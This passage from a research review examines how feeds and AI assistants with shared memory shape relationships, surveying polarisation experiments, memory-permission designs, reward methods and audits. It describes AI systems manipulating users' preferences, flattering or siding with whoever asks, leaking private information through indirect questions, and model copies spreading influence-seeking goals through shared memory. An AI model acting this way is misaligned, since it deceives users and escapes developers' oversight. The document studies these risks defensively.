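Zhang and colleagues seem to disagree with some of this, because friend-of-a-friend suggestions made groups mix more in their simulation. But their system chose at random among all friends of friends, whereas the one Santos and colleagues studied preferred people with many friends in common. The two studies also measured different things, since Zhang and colleagues gave people fixed groups and didn't model their opinions. A system that always suggests the closest friends of friends can keep people in their circle, while a less selective one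 can lead them out of it.

These models all leave out much of what makes a relationship last. In the 2026 model, people accept every suggestion and lose an old contact for each new one. Ana cannot drop a business partner just because an app has suggested a replacement.

### Ties that outlast the algorithm

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what happens after suggestions stop. They simulated a network twice from the same starting point, once with suggestions and once without, and defined the effect at time T as

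effect(T) = measure with suggestions − measure without them

At each step of the simulation, newcomers met some strangers and some friends of friends. During part of it, everyone also received friend suggestions. The measure could be how closely people keep to their own group, or how unequally contacts are distributed.

Suggestions affected ties both directly and indirectly. Suppose the system introduces Ana to Dev, and Dev's friend Elif later meets Ana through him. Ana and Elif would not have met this way without the system's introduction. Such second-hand ties kept forming at a steady rate after the suggestions stopped. The balance between groups gradually returned towards what it would have been without the suggestions, but more slowly than when the researchers removed the second-hand ties.

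Some effects changed direction. Friend-of-a-friend suggestions at first made the number of contacts per person more equal. After the suggestions stopped, contact numbers became much less equal, because earlier members kept their extra contacts and newcomers got no suggestions.

These effects also distort tests that compare users who get suggestions with users who don't, because a new tie can link a user of one kind to a user of the other. Zhang and colleagues simulated such tests and adjusted them for this problem, but the tests still overstated how much similarity-based suggestions separated groups and understated how much friend-of-a-friend suggestions mixed them. Most estimates became less accurate over time.

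In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with real users of X, formerly Twitter. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. They assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people completed the study.

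Switching users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one changed whom they followed. Among users who had chosen the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched followed a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The switched users' views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching users who were used to the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on whom they followed or on their views.

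Gauthier and colleagues think the follows help explain this asymmetry, because a user who has found an activist through the algorithm will keep seeing that activist's posts in a chronological feed. This is plausible but not certain, since people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Following an activist is also a one-way tie to a stranger, so it only distantly resembles a friendship.

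### Rewarding interaction between friends

In January 2018, Facebook changed its main feed to favour posts it expected to start conversations between people, especially friends and relatives. The change is the closest precedent for rewarding a system for what happens between its users. Facebook hoped conversation would replace passive scrolling, but comment counts rise when friends argue as well as when they make plans.

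The Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, reported in 2021 that Facebook's own researchers had found harmful side effects of the new ranking. Angry and divisive posts did well under it, and some publishers and political parties had changed what they posted to suit it. Staff also found that falsehoods and abuse were unusually common among reshared posts. These findings are a serious warning about the reward, but they mostly concern public posts and don't show how the change affected the way particular friends treated each other.

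In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with a chronological feed. The algorithm showed more posts that were emotional and more that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts it chose.

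Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what users say they want, rather than by engagement, would reduce angry and hostile posts but might show people more of what they already agree with. Optimizing an assistant for approval rather than engagement may likewise remove the incentive to provoke Ana but leave an incentive to flatter her.

### Small effects on hostility

Switching off a feed's algorithm may not make people less hostile, even if the algorithm promotes hostile posts. Researchers working with Meta tested changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), chronological feeds, feeds without reshared posts, and feeds with fewer posts from like-minded sources all had no detectable effect on polarisation. The result for reshared posts is especially informative because Facebook's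 own staff had worried about them.

Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on hostility between parties from turning X's algorithm on or off. Their finding about follows is one reason not to treat the 2020 results as proof that feeds never had any effect. The 2020 participants had used those platforms for years, and a few months with a different feed couldn't undo every contact or habit they had acquired.

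A more targeted change did have an effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment that left most of each participant's X feed alone. A browser extension intercepted the feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The extension could move posts that had at least four of them.

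Feeds were ordinary for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. People then rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder.

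The group with the calmer feed saw about 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group, while the group with the more hostile feed saw only 23% more. Adding a few hostile posts may therefore have as much effect as removing many, though the estimates of both effects are too uncertain to establish this. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, and more while reading the hostile one, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters said they hadn't noticed any effect on their use of X.

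Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last, using a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five groups each got a different ranking, and a sixth kept the usual one. One ranking moved compassionate and thoughtful posts up and insulting ones down. Another added news from reliable sources with varied politics. The other three promoted posts that were constructive, appealed to both parties, or contradicted stereotypes about the parties.

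Together, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The first two rankings each had statistically significant effects, and the others had effects in the same direction. The researchers found no change in empathy for the other side or in support for political violence.

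| Experiment | Change to the feed | Period | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Chronological order, no reshares, or fewer like-minded sources | US election campaign | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | About 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
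| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, taken together | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

A platform can improve its feed without losing much use. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people spent about 0.4 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.3 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly in the groups that got extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. People may not enjoy what makes them less hostile, and this may also be true of honest advice about a quarrel.

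An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny. Hidden chatbot arguments moved opinions on basic income by a similar amount, 0.034, though the two studies measured different attitudes. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed. Their extension didn't work on phones, and participants' friends mostly kept their usual feeds. If a user shares fewer angry posts, their friends may become less hostile too, but an experiment on scattered individuals largely misses this spillover. The expectation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on a whole platform.

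*Consensus or conflict?* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) reviewed 60 studies from 2020 to 2025. The evidence that recommender systems change what people see was stronger and more direct than the evidence that they polarise people. Only some of the studies directly observed the full loop in which people's reactions change later recommendations, an example of auto-induced distributional shift.

### From a feed to a conversation

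A feed chooses among posts that already exist, so it can't show Ana an unkind post about Ben if nobody has written one. When Piccardi and colleagues wanted to add hostile posts, they had to borrow them from other participants' feeds. An assistant, however, can write its own sentence about Ben to fit what Ana has just told it, even if nobody else has thought of it.

A feed and an assistant also learn different things about their users. A feed might record that Ana visited Ben's profile four times on Monday, but it can only infer whether she was angry, worried or looking for his phone number. People tell an assistant their reasons, and an assistant with cross-user memory may have both Ana's and Ben's private accounts of the same quarrel. Most feeds have nothing like this, although a platform that also reads private messages might.

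Feeds already show each person something different, but a post has an author and usually other readers who can answer it. Stray and colleagues could record 196 million posts and comments and compare what different groups saw. An assistant's reply to Ana exists only in her conversation. Ben may never see it, and the reply he gets is a poor comparison because he asked a different question. Coworkers who want to know whether the assistant treats them alike therefore have no shared record to check.

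The incentives also differ, and the assistant's are usually better. Social media platforms largely rank posts by predicted clicks, comments and viewing time, whereas many assistants learn from ratings of single replies. The effects of Facebook and Twitter are therefore a poor guide to those of an assistant whose maker ignores how often people return, but a much better guide to those of one that is rewarded when colleagues interact more.

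Facebook's experience also suggests that users will adapt. Publishers and political parties learned what the ranking favoured and wrote accordingly. If Ana and Ben discover that their assistant tends to accept whichever complaint comes first, each has a reason to complain early. The assistant's own behaviour would then make the accounts it collects more hostile, even if it had no aim of starting a quarrel.

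The findings on introductions apply best to an assistant with cross-user memory, because suggesting whom to consult is much the same act in a reply as in a sidebar. LinkedIn's experiments show that such suggestions can affect careers. These findings are less relevant to Ana and Ben, who already know each other. The simulations of divided networks apply even less to a firm of three, where everyone has to deal with everyone else, but they are more relevant to a large company whose assistant keeps sending people to colleagues they already agree with.

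The small effects on hostility are harder to interpret. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, participants initially saw about 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile by the researchers' definition. Removing nearly all the hostile posts for a week warmed participants' feelings by two degrees. This is a reason to doubt that a few slanted remarks from an assistant will end a partnership. But the posts were about millions of strangers, and most readers hadn't asked for them. Ana may be easier or harder to influence about a colleague, and the experiments on feeds can't show which.

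The finding that ties persist does apply to shared memory, and it affects how to read a null result. Suppose a company turns off its assistant's shared memory and finds, two months later, that colleagues get on no better. The memory may have been harmless, or it may already have changed who consults whom and who avoids whom, and those habits may have continued without it. Gauthier and colleagues could tell these possibilities apart on X only because some users were not already using the algorithm. A company would likewise need to start studying some teams before they first turned the memory on.

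## Limits on what the model stores, shares and is rewarded for

The surest way to keep Ana's complaint from Ben is to give each user a separate memory, but users then lose what the assistant could have learned from their colleagues. *Who Remembers What?* measured this loss with simulated users and seven AI agents, mostly on coding tasks. Compared with no memory, separate memories raised the share of tasks the agents passed by 8.8 percentage points, a single shared pool raised it by 11.5, and a design that chose who could read each entry raised it by 16.3. The gain from separate memories was therefore up to 7.5 points smaller than the gain from sharing. Sharing looks unusually valuable here because many tasks came up again for other users, but on tasks nobody had tried before, the selective design still gained 10.1 points and the single pool 5.5.

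The selective design splits the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part, and gives each to a different writer. The writer that receives the protected part can save only to the memory of the user who owns that part. In tests, at most 0.02% of probes found a planted private fact in a store it should not have reached. But those facts were about the user who held them, such as the details on a half-filled loan application, whereas Ana's complaint is about somebody else.

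### Permissions on agents and files

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose a store with a private tier for each user and a shared tier. Every entry carries a permanent provenance record of who contributed it, when, which agents produced it and which resources they used, such as files or databases. Two graphs hold the current permissions. One links users to the agents they may use, and the other links agents to the resources they may open. When agent a serves user u at time t, an entry m from the shared tier is available if

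agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Suppose an agent used the firm's salary file to write an entry. If Ben's agent may not open that file, it can't read the entry either. If the firm lets it open the file in March and withdraws permission in April, the entry becomes available and then unavailable again.

This does not protect Ana's complaint, because it involved no file and passed through an assistant that all three partners may use. Whether Ben's conversation can draw on the complaint depends on what the system writes to the shared tier. For that tier, the system prompts a language model to extract generally applicable knowledge and remove "any user-specific details". The model might drop the complaint, but since Ana is the user in that conversation, it could instead remove every detail about her and keep "Ben misses deadlines".

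In a test where five simulated users asked questions about 609 news articles, sharing memories cut the number of searches and other outside calls by up to 61% when half of the questions overlapped. Accuracy was slightly higher than with separate memories. In another test, Rezazadeh and colleagues granted and withdrew permissions over time, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use. They didn't check in these tests whether a sensitive remark could get through the rewriting step, and they acknowledge that their models may sometimes breach the policies.

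### Who was present

A rule based on people instead of files fits the complaint better. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, attaches to each entry its audience, meaning the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The entry may enter the context of a later conversation only if

current viewers ⊆ recorded audience

If the software can't tell who is present, it assumes that everyone is, and supplies only public entries.

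Liu designed the rule for a personal assistant with one owner, who can see everything. The table adapts the rule to three equal partners and shows when the assistant could use an entry.

| Where the assistant learned it | Ana alone | Ben alone | Ana and Chloe | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's private chat | Yes | No | No | No |
| A channel with Ana and Chloe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A channel with all three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

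This rule would have kept Ana's complaint out of Ben's conversation on Wednesday. It prevents silent influence as well as leaks, because information the model doesn't have can't affect its advice. It would also cover the private channel that Ana and Chloe later open to the firm, since once Ben joins, the channel has a viewer who was not in the original audience. But adopting Liu's original version would need care. If Ben were the assistant's owner, he would count as part of every audience, including that of Ana's private chat.

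If a system builds a profile of Ben from everybody's remarks, nobody can tell which sentence came from which audience. Liu's system therefore withholds such combined summaries from everyone except the owner.

In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. All 16 scenarios that should have triggered the public-only fallback did. Liu points out that the rule itself excludes forbidden facts, so the test mainly checks that the software applies the rule correctly.

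Liu makes no claim about how useful the resulting assistant is. One drawback is that it can't use some information that both users already know. Suppose Ana and Ben each tell the assistant, in separate chats, that the client has moved a meeting to Tuesday. When they plan the week together, the assistant can't use either entry, because each entry's audience is only the person who provided it. Liu accepts this overblocking because merging the audiences would require the system to infer that both people know the same thing, and a wrong inference would leak information.

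### Private and public labels

Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, leave the decision to a language model, which labels every new entry private or public. The search index then enforces the label:

user u may read entry m if m is public, or if m is private and belongs to u

The second step is reliable because the index never returns one user's private entries to another. The first step requires the model to judge whether information is public or private. Its instructions treat team meetings and deadlines as signs of public information, and direct messages and personal preferences as signs of private information. Ana's complaint has signs of both because it is a direct message about deadlines.

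An entry wrongly labeled public would be available to the whole firm, because AIM can limit an entry to one user but not to a group of users. Only the user who created an entry may update or delete it, so Ben could not correct Ana's account of him.

Johnson and colleagues tested AIM on 672 invented interactions by 93 users in coding, customer support, education and travel planning. The best of five models labeled 96.0% of entries correctly. If errors are independent, a user with 20 entries has a 56% chance of at least one wrong label (1 − 0.96²⁰). Some errors would hide useful facts and others would expose private ones, but the 96.0% average doesn't distinguish between them. The four subjects don't include quarrels between colleagues, which are probably harder to label.

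AIM was also of limited use. The best model chose exactly the right operations, such as saving, finding or deleting an entry, in 58.8% of interactions. Relevance scores for retrieved entries were no higher than 45.0%. Chloe might therefore miss a decision meant for the whole firm, even if AIM had labelled it correctly.

### What access rules cost

*GateMem* (2026) compared ways of protecting a shared memory in 91 long, simulated episodes with several people. Its tests include legitimate requests, which the assistant should answer in full, and requests for protected information, which it should refuse or answer only in part. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 with three kinds of memory.

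| Setting | Memory | Legitimate requests answered properly | Protected requests mishandled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Whole history in the context | 91.4% | 10.4% |
| Medical | Search | 64.8% | 25.0% |
| Medical | Search with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% |
| Office | Whole history in the context | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Office | Search | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Office | Search with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% |

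In the medical setting, access rules cut violations by more than half but also removed over two fifths of the system's usefulness. In the office setting, they cut violations by a third without reducing usefulness, but one in five requests made under the rules still led to a violation.

Stricter enforcement can do better when somebody has already written down what is secret and who may know it. In *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026), software outside the model first freezes those permissions, then generates each user's reply in a separate context and checks it for forbidden text. On Muses-Bench, the multi-user test described earlier, it prevented leaks in all the attack settings with four models, and usefulness rose. But it could help only if the firm had listed Ana's complaint as a secret. The final check looks for particular strings, so it would miss hints, which the separate contexts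 would have to prevent.

A firm can also share only finished work, which avoids the need to sort remarks. The system in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) saves task settings, tool configurations and generated outputs in a shared workspace, but never conversations. Colleagues can then reuse a report without the chat that produced it. Ana's complaint could still reach Ben if it had influenced a sentence in the report, but he could at least read that sentence and object.

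### Rules for what users say about each other

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that controlling access to memories does not determine which ones should become shared and lasting. For remarks that one user makes about another, three rules seem worth trying, though none of the experiments above tests them.

One limit is that the system should store no judgement of a user that rests on another user's account. It could store that a draft due on Monday arrived on Wednesday, if the project records show this, or that Ana wants drafts two days early, which is a fact about Ana. It would not store "Ben misses deadlines" on Ana's word. Adding "according to Ana" is probably too weak a protection, since the agents in Kwon's experiments treated confident entries as true whether or not they named a source.

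The ban shouldn't stop users from keeping their own records. Someone whose colleague repeatedly insults them may need dated notes in their own words, and an assistant that forgot each incident would be a poor adviser. The ban could cover shared entries and the assistant's conclusions about people, but exempt users' private notes. The firm would still lose some accurate warnings. For example, Chloe might give Ben an urgent project because the assistant had kept no record of a real problem.

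Before sharing a remark, the system could also require consent from Ana, who made it in confidence, and from Ben, whom it is about. But asking Ben for consent would reveal that Ana had complained. The partners could avoid this by agreeing in advance on the kinds of information the assistant may share, such as workload and holidays. For anything more specific, Ana would approve the wording first, and Ben would then see it before anyone else. This gives Ben a veto over fair criticism, so it should apply only to the assistant's memory, and Ana must remain free to speak to him or Chloe herself. In a larger firm, an employee may also find it hard to refuse a manager's request for consent.

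The assistant could tell users when someone else's information shaped an answer, with a notice such as "This suggestion draws on a preference that Ana agreed to share." Liu's system already records which memory entries enter the model's context, so the software could produce these notices without relying on the model to explain itself. But the record doesn't show which entries affected the answer, so some notices would name people whose information had no effect on it.

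An anonymous notice would not protect Ana, because Ben has only two partners. If the assistant can't tell Ben about the information without breaking a confidence, it shouldn't use the information in his conversation. A notice would mainly give Ben a chance to reply. It might not protect him from being influenced, since the labels that Cheng and colleagues tested changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its effect on them.

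### Credit for one user at a time

These memory rules do not change the habits a model learns in training. Per-user credit removes the reward for upsetting Ana through Ben, but not the reward for flattery.

The reward also depends on how long the maker keeps counting a user's reactions. In the earlier model, in which each partner returned half of the other's coldness, advice that directly made Ben colder by 1 left him 1.33 colder in the end, because the extra 0.33 came back to him through Ana. If the maker credits advice to Ben with his use over the following months, part of the reward will come from the quarrel, even though the calculation never includes Ana's data. To exclude that part, the maker would have to stop counting when the conversation ends, but then it would also stop rewarding advice whose benefits take weeks to appear.

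Training a separate adapter for each user would also keep their feedback separate in the weights. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that adjusts a model whose main weights stay fixed. A common design replaces a weight matrix W with W + PQ, where P and Q are much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and PQ has rank 8, P and Q together have 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Ana's feedback would change only her adapter, which the software would load only for her, and the company could delete it when she left.

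This too is a proposal as a way to protect relationships. One user provides little data, so an adapter would learn slowly and miss what it could have learned from other users' data. It might also learn to flatter Ana more precisely than a shared model could, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to treat gullible users differently. The shared main model would keep any habits it had already learned from pooled data.

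### Removing the relationship from the reward

Per-user credit discards useful spillovers along with harmful ones. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a more selective method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and a working relationship seems to qualify too. The method removes any reward that an action earns by changing the delicate part.

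Let a be the action the system is considering, d a default action, and Z(d) the delicate state that would have followed from the default. The action's score is

score(a) = R(a, Z(d)) − R(d, Z(d))

where R is the expected reward. The system takes credit for everything a does except its effect on Z. In a causal diagram, this cuts the path from the action through the delicate state to the reward.

For Ana and Ben, let d be neutral advice and Z the state of their relationship. The numbers below are again invented. In the second row, the assistant asks Ben to keep his schedule in a shared file. He finds this tedious, but it makes Ana's planning easier.

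| What the assistant does for Ben | Ben's result | Ana's result, through the relationship | Ana's result, through the work | Credit per user | Pooled reward | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with him, and they quarrel | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Has him share his schedule | −0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Urges an apology, and they plan more work | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

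Only the path-specific score encourages the shared schedule and discourages the quarrel. But it also discourages the apology, because the benefit of the apology passes through the relationship.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to get an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent computes its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent adapts and takes the short way. It has no incentive to pull the person out, and an assistant trained this way would have no incentive to end a quarrel it hadn't caused.

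They then tried the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues built, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service. They estimated the default in three ways: freezing interests at their starting point, simulating random recommendations, and assuming that each reader's favourite topic grows slightly more popular at every step. All three slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping produced less drift than these methods at first but more by the end.

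The drift slowed but did not stop, because even random recommendations change readers in this simulation. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless, a condition they call stability. This condition may not hold when partners quarrel, since flattering Ben can damage his relationship with Ana as a side effect.

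The default is also hard to know, since nobody observes how Ben and Ana would have got on after different advice. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify effects over several steps without further assumptions. They could calculate the default because they had written the simulation. An assistant's developer would have to estimate it with a model of how colleagues behave, and errors in that model would distort the reward.

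### A penalty for changing people

A developer can also estimate how much a system would change its users and penalise it for doing so, instead of removing an incentive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first trained a model to predict how simulated users' preferences would develop, using records of what those users had seen and chosen. They then used the model to simulate the same users with a new recommender. Finally, they compared the result with two "safe" patterns: preferences that stay the same, and preferences that develop under random recommendations, which they call natural shifts.

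Let x be the item a user picks, described as a list of numbers, and u the user's preferences in the same form. Engagement is the product x·u, which is high when the item suits the user. The distance from a safe pattern is

D = sum over time of the average of (x·u − x·u_safe)

where u_safe is what the preferences would have been in the safe pattern. D is large if people enjoy the recommendations only because the system has changed them. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of three scores with equal weight: engagement with the user's actual preferences, their starting preferences and their natural ones.

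The researchers compared recommenders that aimed for immediate engagement with ones that planned ahead. In this comparison, the recommenders had access to the true rules governing the simulated users.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
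| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the planning recommender got the most engagement by pushing users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. With their original tastes, users would on average have disliked what it showed them. The penalty largely prevented this. It reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but a company would notice. The increase in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

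A real developer wouldn't know the true rules. When the researchers trained the recommender on their estimated user model instead, the penalty reduced engagement by only about 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, and raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52. The estimates were accurate enough to rank the recommenders correctly. But the users were still simulated, and the researchers had chosen a setting where the recommender is rewarded for manipulation.

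The recommender that optimized only for immediate engagement also shifted users' preferences, though less than the one that planned ahead. Rewarding an assistant separately for each user, within a single conversation, may have a similar problem. This removes the reward for a long campaign of influence, but the assistant can still change people gradually through pleasing replies.

To penalise changes in relationships, a maker would need to estimate how Ana and Ben treat each other and choose a baseline to compare that with. Random advice to two angry partners would be a poor baseline, although random recommendations make some sense as one for films. Teams whose assistant keeps no shared memory might be a better choice. The penalty would still treat an unusual reconciliation much like an unusual quarrel, because both depart from the baseline.

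### Influence that people want

No setting of the penalty could prevent all influence. If the assistant says nothing about Ana's complaint, Ben goes into Friday's meeting unprepared, and that affects the partnership too. The partners also wouldn't want an adviser with no effect on them. Several of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed had gone to AI hoping to get on better with someone.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both methods above ignore people's preferences about their own preferences. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so he would welcome a recommender that changed his taste. Neither a causal diagram nor a comparison with random recommendations can distinguish that change from an unwanted one. Ashton and Franklin argue that the system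 has to learn what the user thinks of the change.

People also care how a change comes about. Ana might want to be less irritated by Ben and welcome open reminders of his good work, but resent the assistant slipping the same reminders into unrelated answers. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that can predict such a change should ask first, much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. The assistant could ask Ana whether she would like help seeing the quarrel from Ben's side.

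Ashton and Franklin's proposal was for one user and a recommender, but a relationship has two people, and neither can consent for the other. Ben's wish to save the partnership doesn't entitle the assistant to talk Ana out of leaving it. A workable version might let each partner set goals for their own behaviour and count a change in the relationship towards the reward only if both had asked for it. The assistant could then receive the +0.4 for the apology in the table, but not the reward for the quarrel. This extends their idea, and nobody appears to have tested it.

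They admit that a system that has to respect people's wishes about their preferences could try to change those wishes first. Similarly, rewarding an assistant for requested changes gives it an incentive to encourage requests. The partners could reduce this risk by writing down their goals together at a calm time, without letting the assistant propose any.

### Memory that people can read and undo

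All of these limits will sometimes fail, and what happens next depends on whether the failure changed saved text or the model's weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on an AI safety forum, distinguishes readable, bounded updates from opaque, unbounded ones. Saved text is usually readable, and it is bounded if the system limits how far its notes can take it from the model its maker tested. Changes to weights are usually harder to read, and repeated changes can take a model arbitrarily far from the tested version. The post treats these distinctions as matters of degree, since researchers can interpret some weight changes.

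The partners can read a sentence such as "Ben misses deadlines" in a text store, look up who contributed it and delete it. They can't do this if months of feedback have made the model quicker to take sides, because that change is in the model's weights rather than in text. The maker can return to an earlier version of the weights, but everyone then loses whatever the model has learned since. Giving each user a separate adapter would limit that loss to one user, although neither Ana nor Ben could read what their own adapter contained.

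Deleting text also doesn't guarantee that an assistant will stop revealing it. *GateMem* tested whether assistants would reveal or confirm information after a user had asked them to forget it. GPT-5.4 with search and access rules failed 4.0% of these tests in the medical setting, 6.3% in the office, 14.1% in households and 16.1% in education. Indirect questions were especially effective at drawing out the information. Ben might still learn of a complaint Ana had deleted by asking whether she had ever mentioned his deadlines. Readable entries can also mislead. Only a record of its source would show that the entry "check the dates in Ben's drafts" began with a grievance.

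The forum post also describes how goals could spread through shared memory. Suppose the copy of the model talking to Ana concludes that the partners work best apart, and saves this as general advice. The copies talking to Ben and Chloe then read the advice and start following it, although no user asked for it and no developer trained the model to follow it. The post cites researcher Alex Mallen's argument that goals of gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because they give a model a reason to pass them on. Shared memory would let models pass on goals without people's help, which chatbots have needed in the cases the post describes so far. For example, some persuaded users to share prompts that recreate a particular persona.

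Such a goal is easier to notice when it is written as text, but also easier to copy. Liu's audience rule would help if the system treated the advice as coming from Ana's private chat, because the copies in Ben's and Chloe's conversations could then never read it. But if the system treated the advice as the assistant's own idea and marked it public, the rule would let those copies read it.

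## How influence on relationships can be detected, and what the law requires

An auditor could read everything the assistant wrote to Ana and Ben and find nothing wrong. On Monday it encouraged Ana to be firm about the largest client. On Wednesday it encouraged Ben to say plainly that his workload was unfair. Each reply was reasonable advice to the person who asked, but together they left Ana and Ben ready to fight at Friday's meeting.

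In the game of Chicken, an auditor who doesn't match Ana's conversations with Ben's can't tell a scheme that keeps the client from one that sometimes loses it. In one of the stable schemes described earlier, the assistant tells each partner to hold firm a quarter of the time, but never both at once, and they never lose the client. Suppose it instead tells both to hold firm in the same quarter of cases and both to yield in the rest. Each partner gets the same mix of advice as before, but if they follow it, they lose the client a quarter of the time.

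Developers therefore need to examine pairs of users or, in a larger company, teams. They can examine pairs using only a copy of the model, by changing its memory or giving it both sides of a dispute. To learn what happens to real relationships, they need experiments on whole teams.

### Answering Ben with and without Ana's entries

A tester gives the model Ben's question about his workload with the full memory store, then asks it again after removing everything that came from Ana. Yang, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for office and database tasks. For advice about people, the tester could count how often the model urges Ben to give way:

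effect = P(urges him to give way, with Ana's entries) − P(urges him to give way, without them)

A model's replies vary by chance, so one pair of replies shows very little. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% takes about 200 replies of each kind, by the rough rule used earlier (8v/e², with v about 0.25 and e 0.1). Collecting this many is easy because no user has to read them.

The replies might also change just because the context is longer. A careful tester would add a version that replaces Ana's complaint with an unrelated note of the same length.

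A difference between the versions doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If the complaint leads the assistant to suggest a delivery schedule, Ben may be better off. The test shows that Ana's words affected the advice Ben received, but somebody still has to judge whether she would have allowed that and whether the advice serves him.

Finding no difference between the two versions isn't fully reassuring either. Suppose last week's advice to Ben drew on Ana's complaint, and the assistant saved that advice in Ben's own notes. Removing Ana's entries leaves the saved advice in place, so both versions contain her influence and the test misses it. A provenance record would help the tester find such entries, but it wouldn't help with habits in the model's weights, which are the same in both versions.

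### Both sides of the same dispute

To test for the habit of siding with whoever is asking, a tester can submit Ana's account of a dispute in one conversation and Ben's in another. Let p be the share of disputes in which the model tells the first person they are right, and q the share in which it tells the second person so. Adding p and q counts the disputes where it backs both people twice, and those where it backs only one of them once. It follows that

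P(backs both) = p + q − 1 + P(backs neither)

If the model sides with the asker in 80% of disputes, whichever of the two people asks, it tells both people they are right in at least 60% of disputes. The exact share depends on how much the two sets of cases overlap.

| Asker backed, from each side | Both told they are right, at least | If the two replies are independent | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
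| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 65% | 30% | 42% | 65% |
| 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |

If a model always sided with the same person in a dispute, whichever of the two asked, it would side with the asker in exactly half of its answers across both people. A higher rate means that in some disputes it is telling both people they are right.

Tests that give a model only one person's account of a dispute can't measure how often it would side with both people. Cheng and colleagues found that models took the writer's side in 51% of disputes, but they tested only accounts from writers the forum had blamed. Suppose, for illustration, that the same models would also back the other person in 90% of those disputes. They would then side with both people in at least 41% of them.

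Sometimes both people are partly right. Ben did miss the deadlines, and Ana was short with him. The test is clearer if it scores questions where the answers conflict, such as which partner should lead the client's work.

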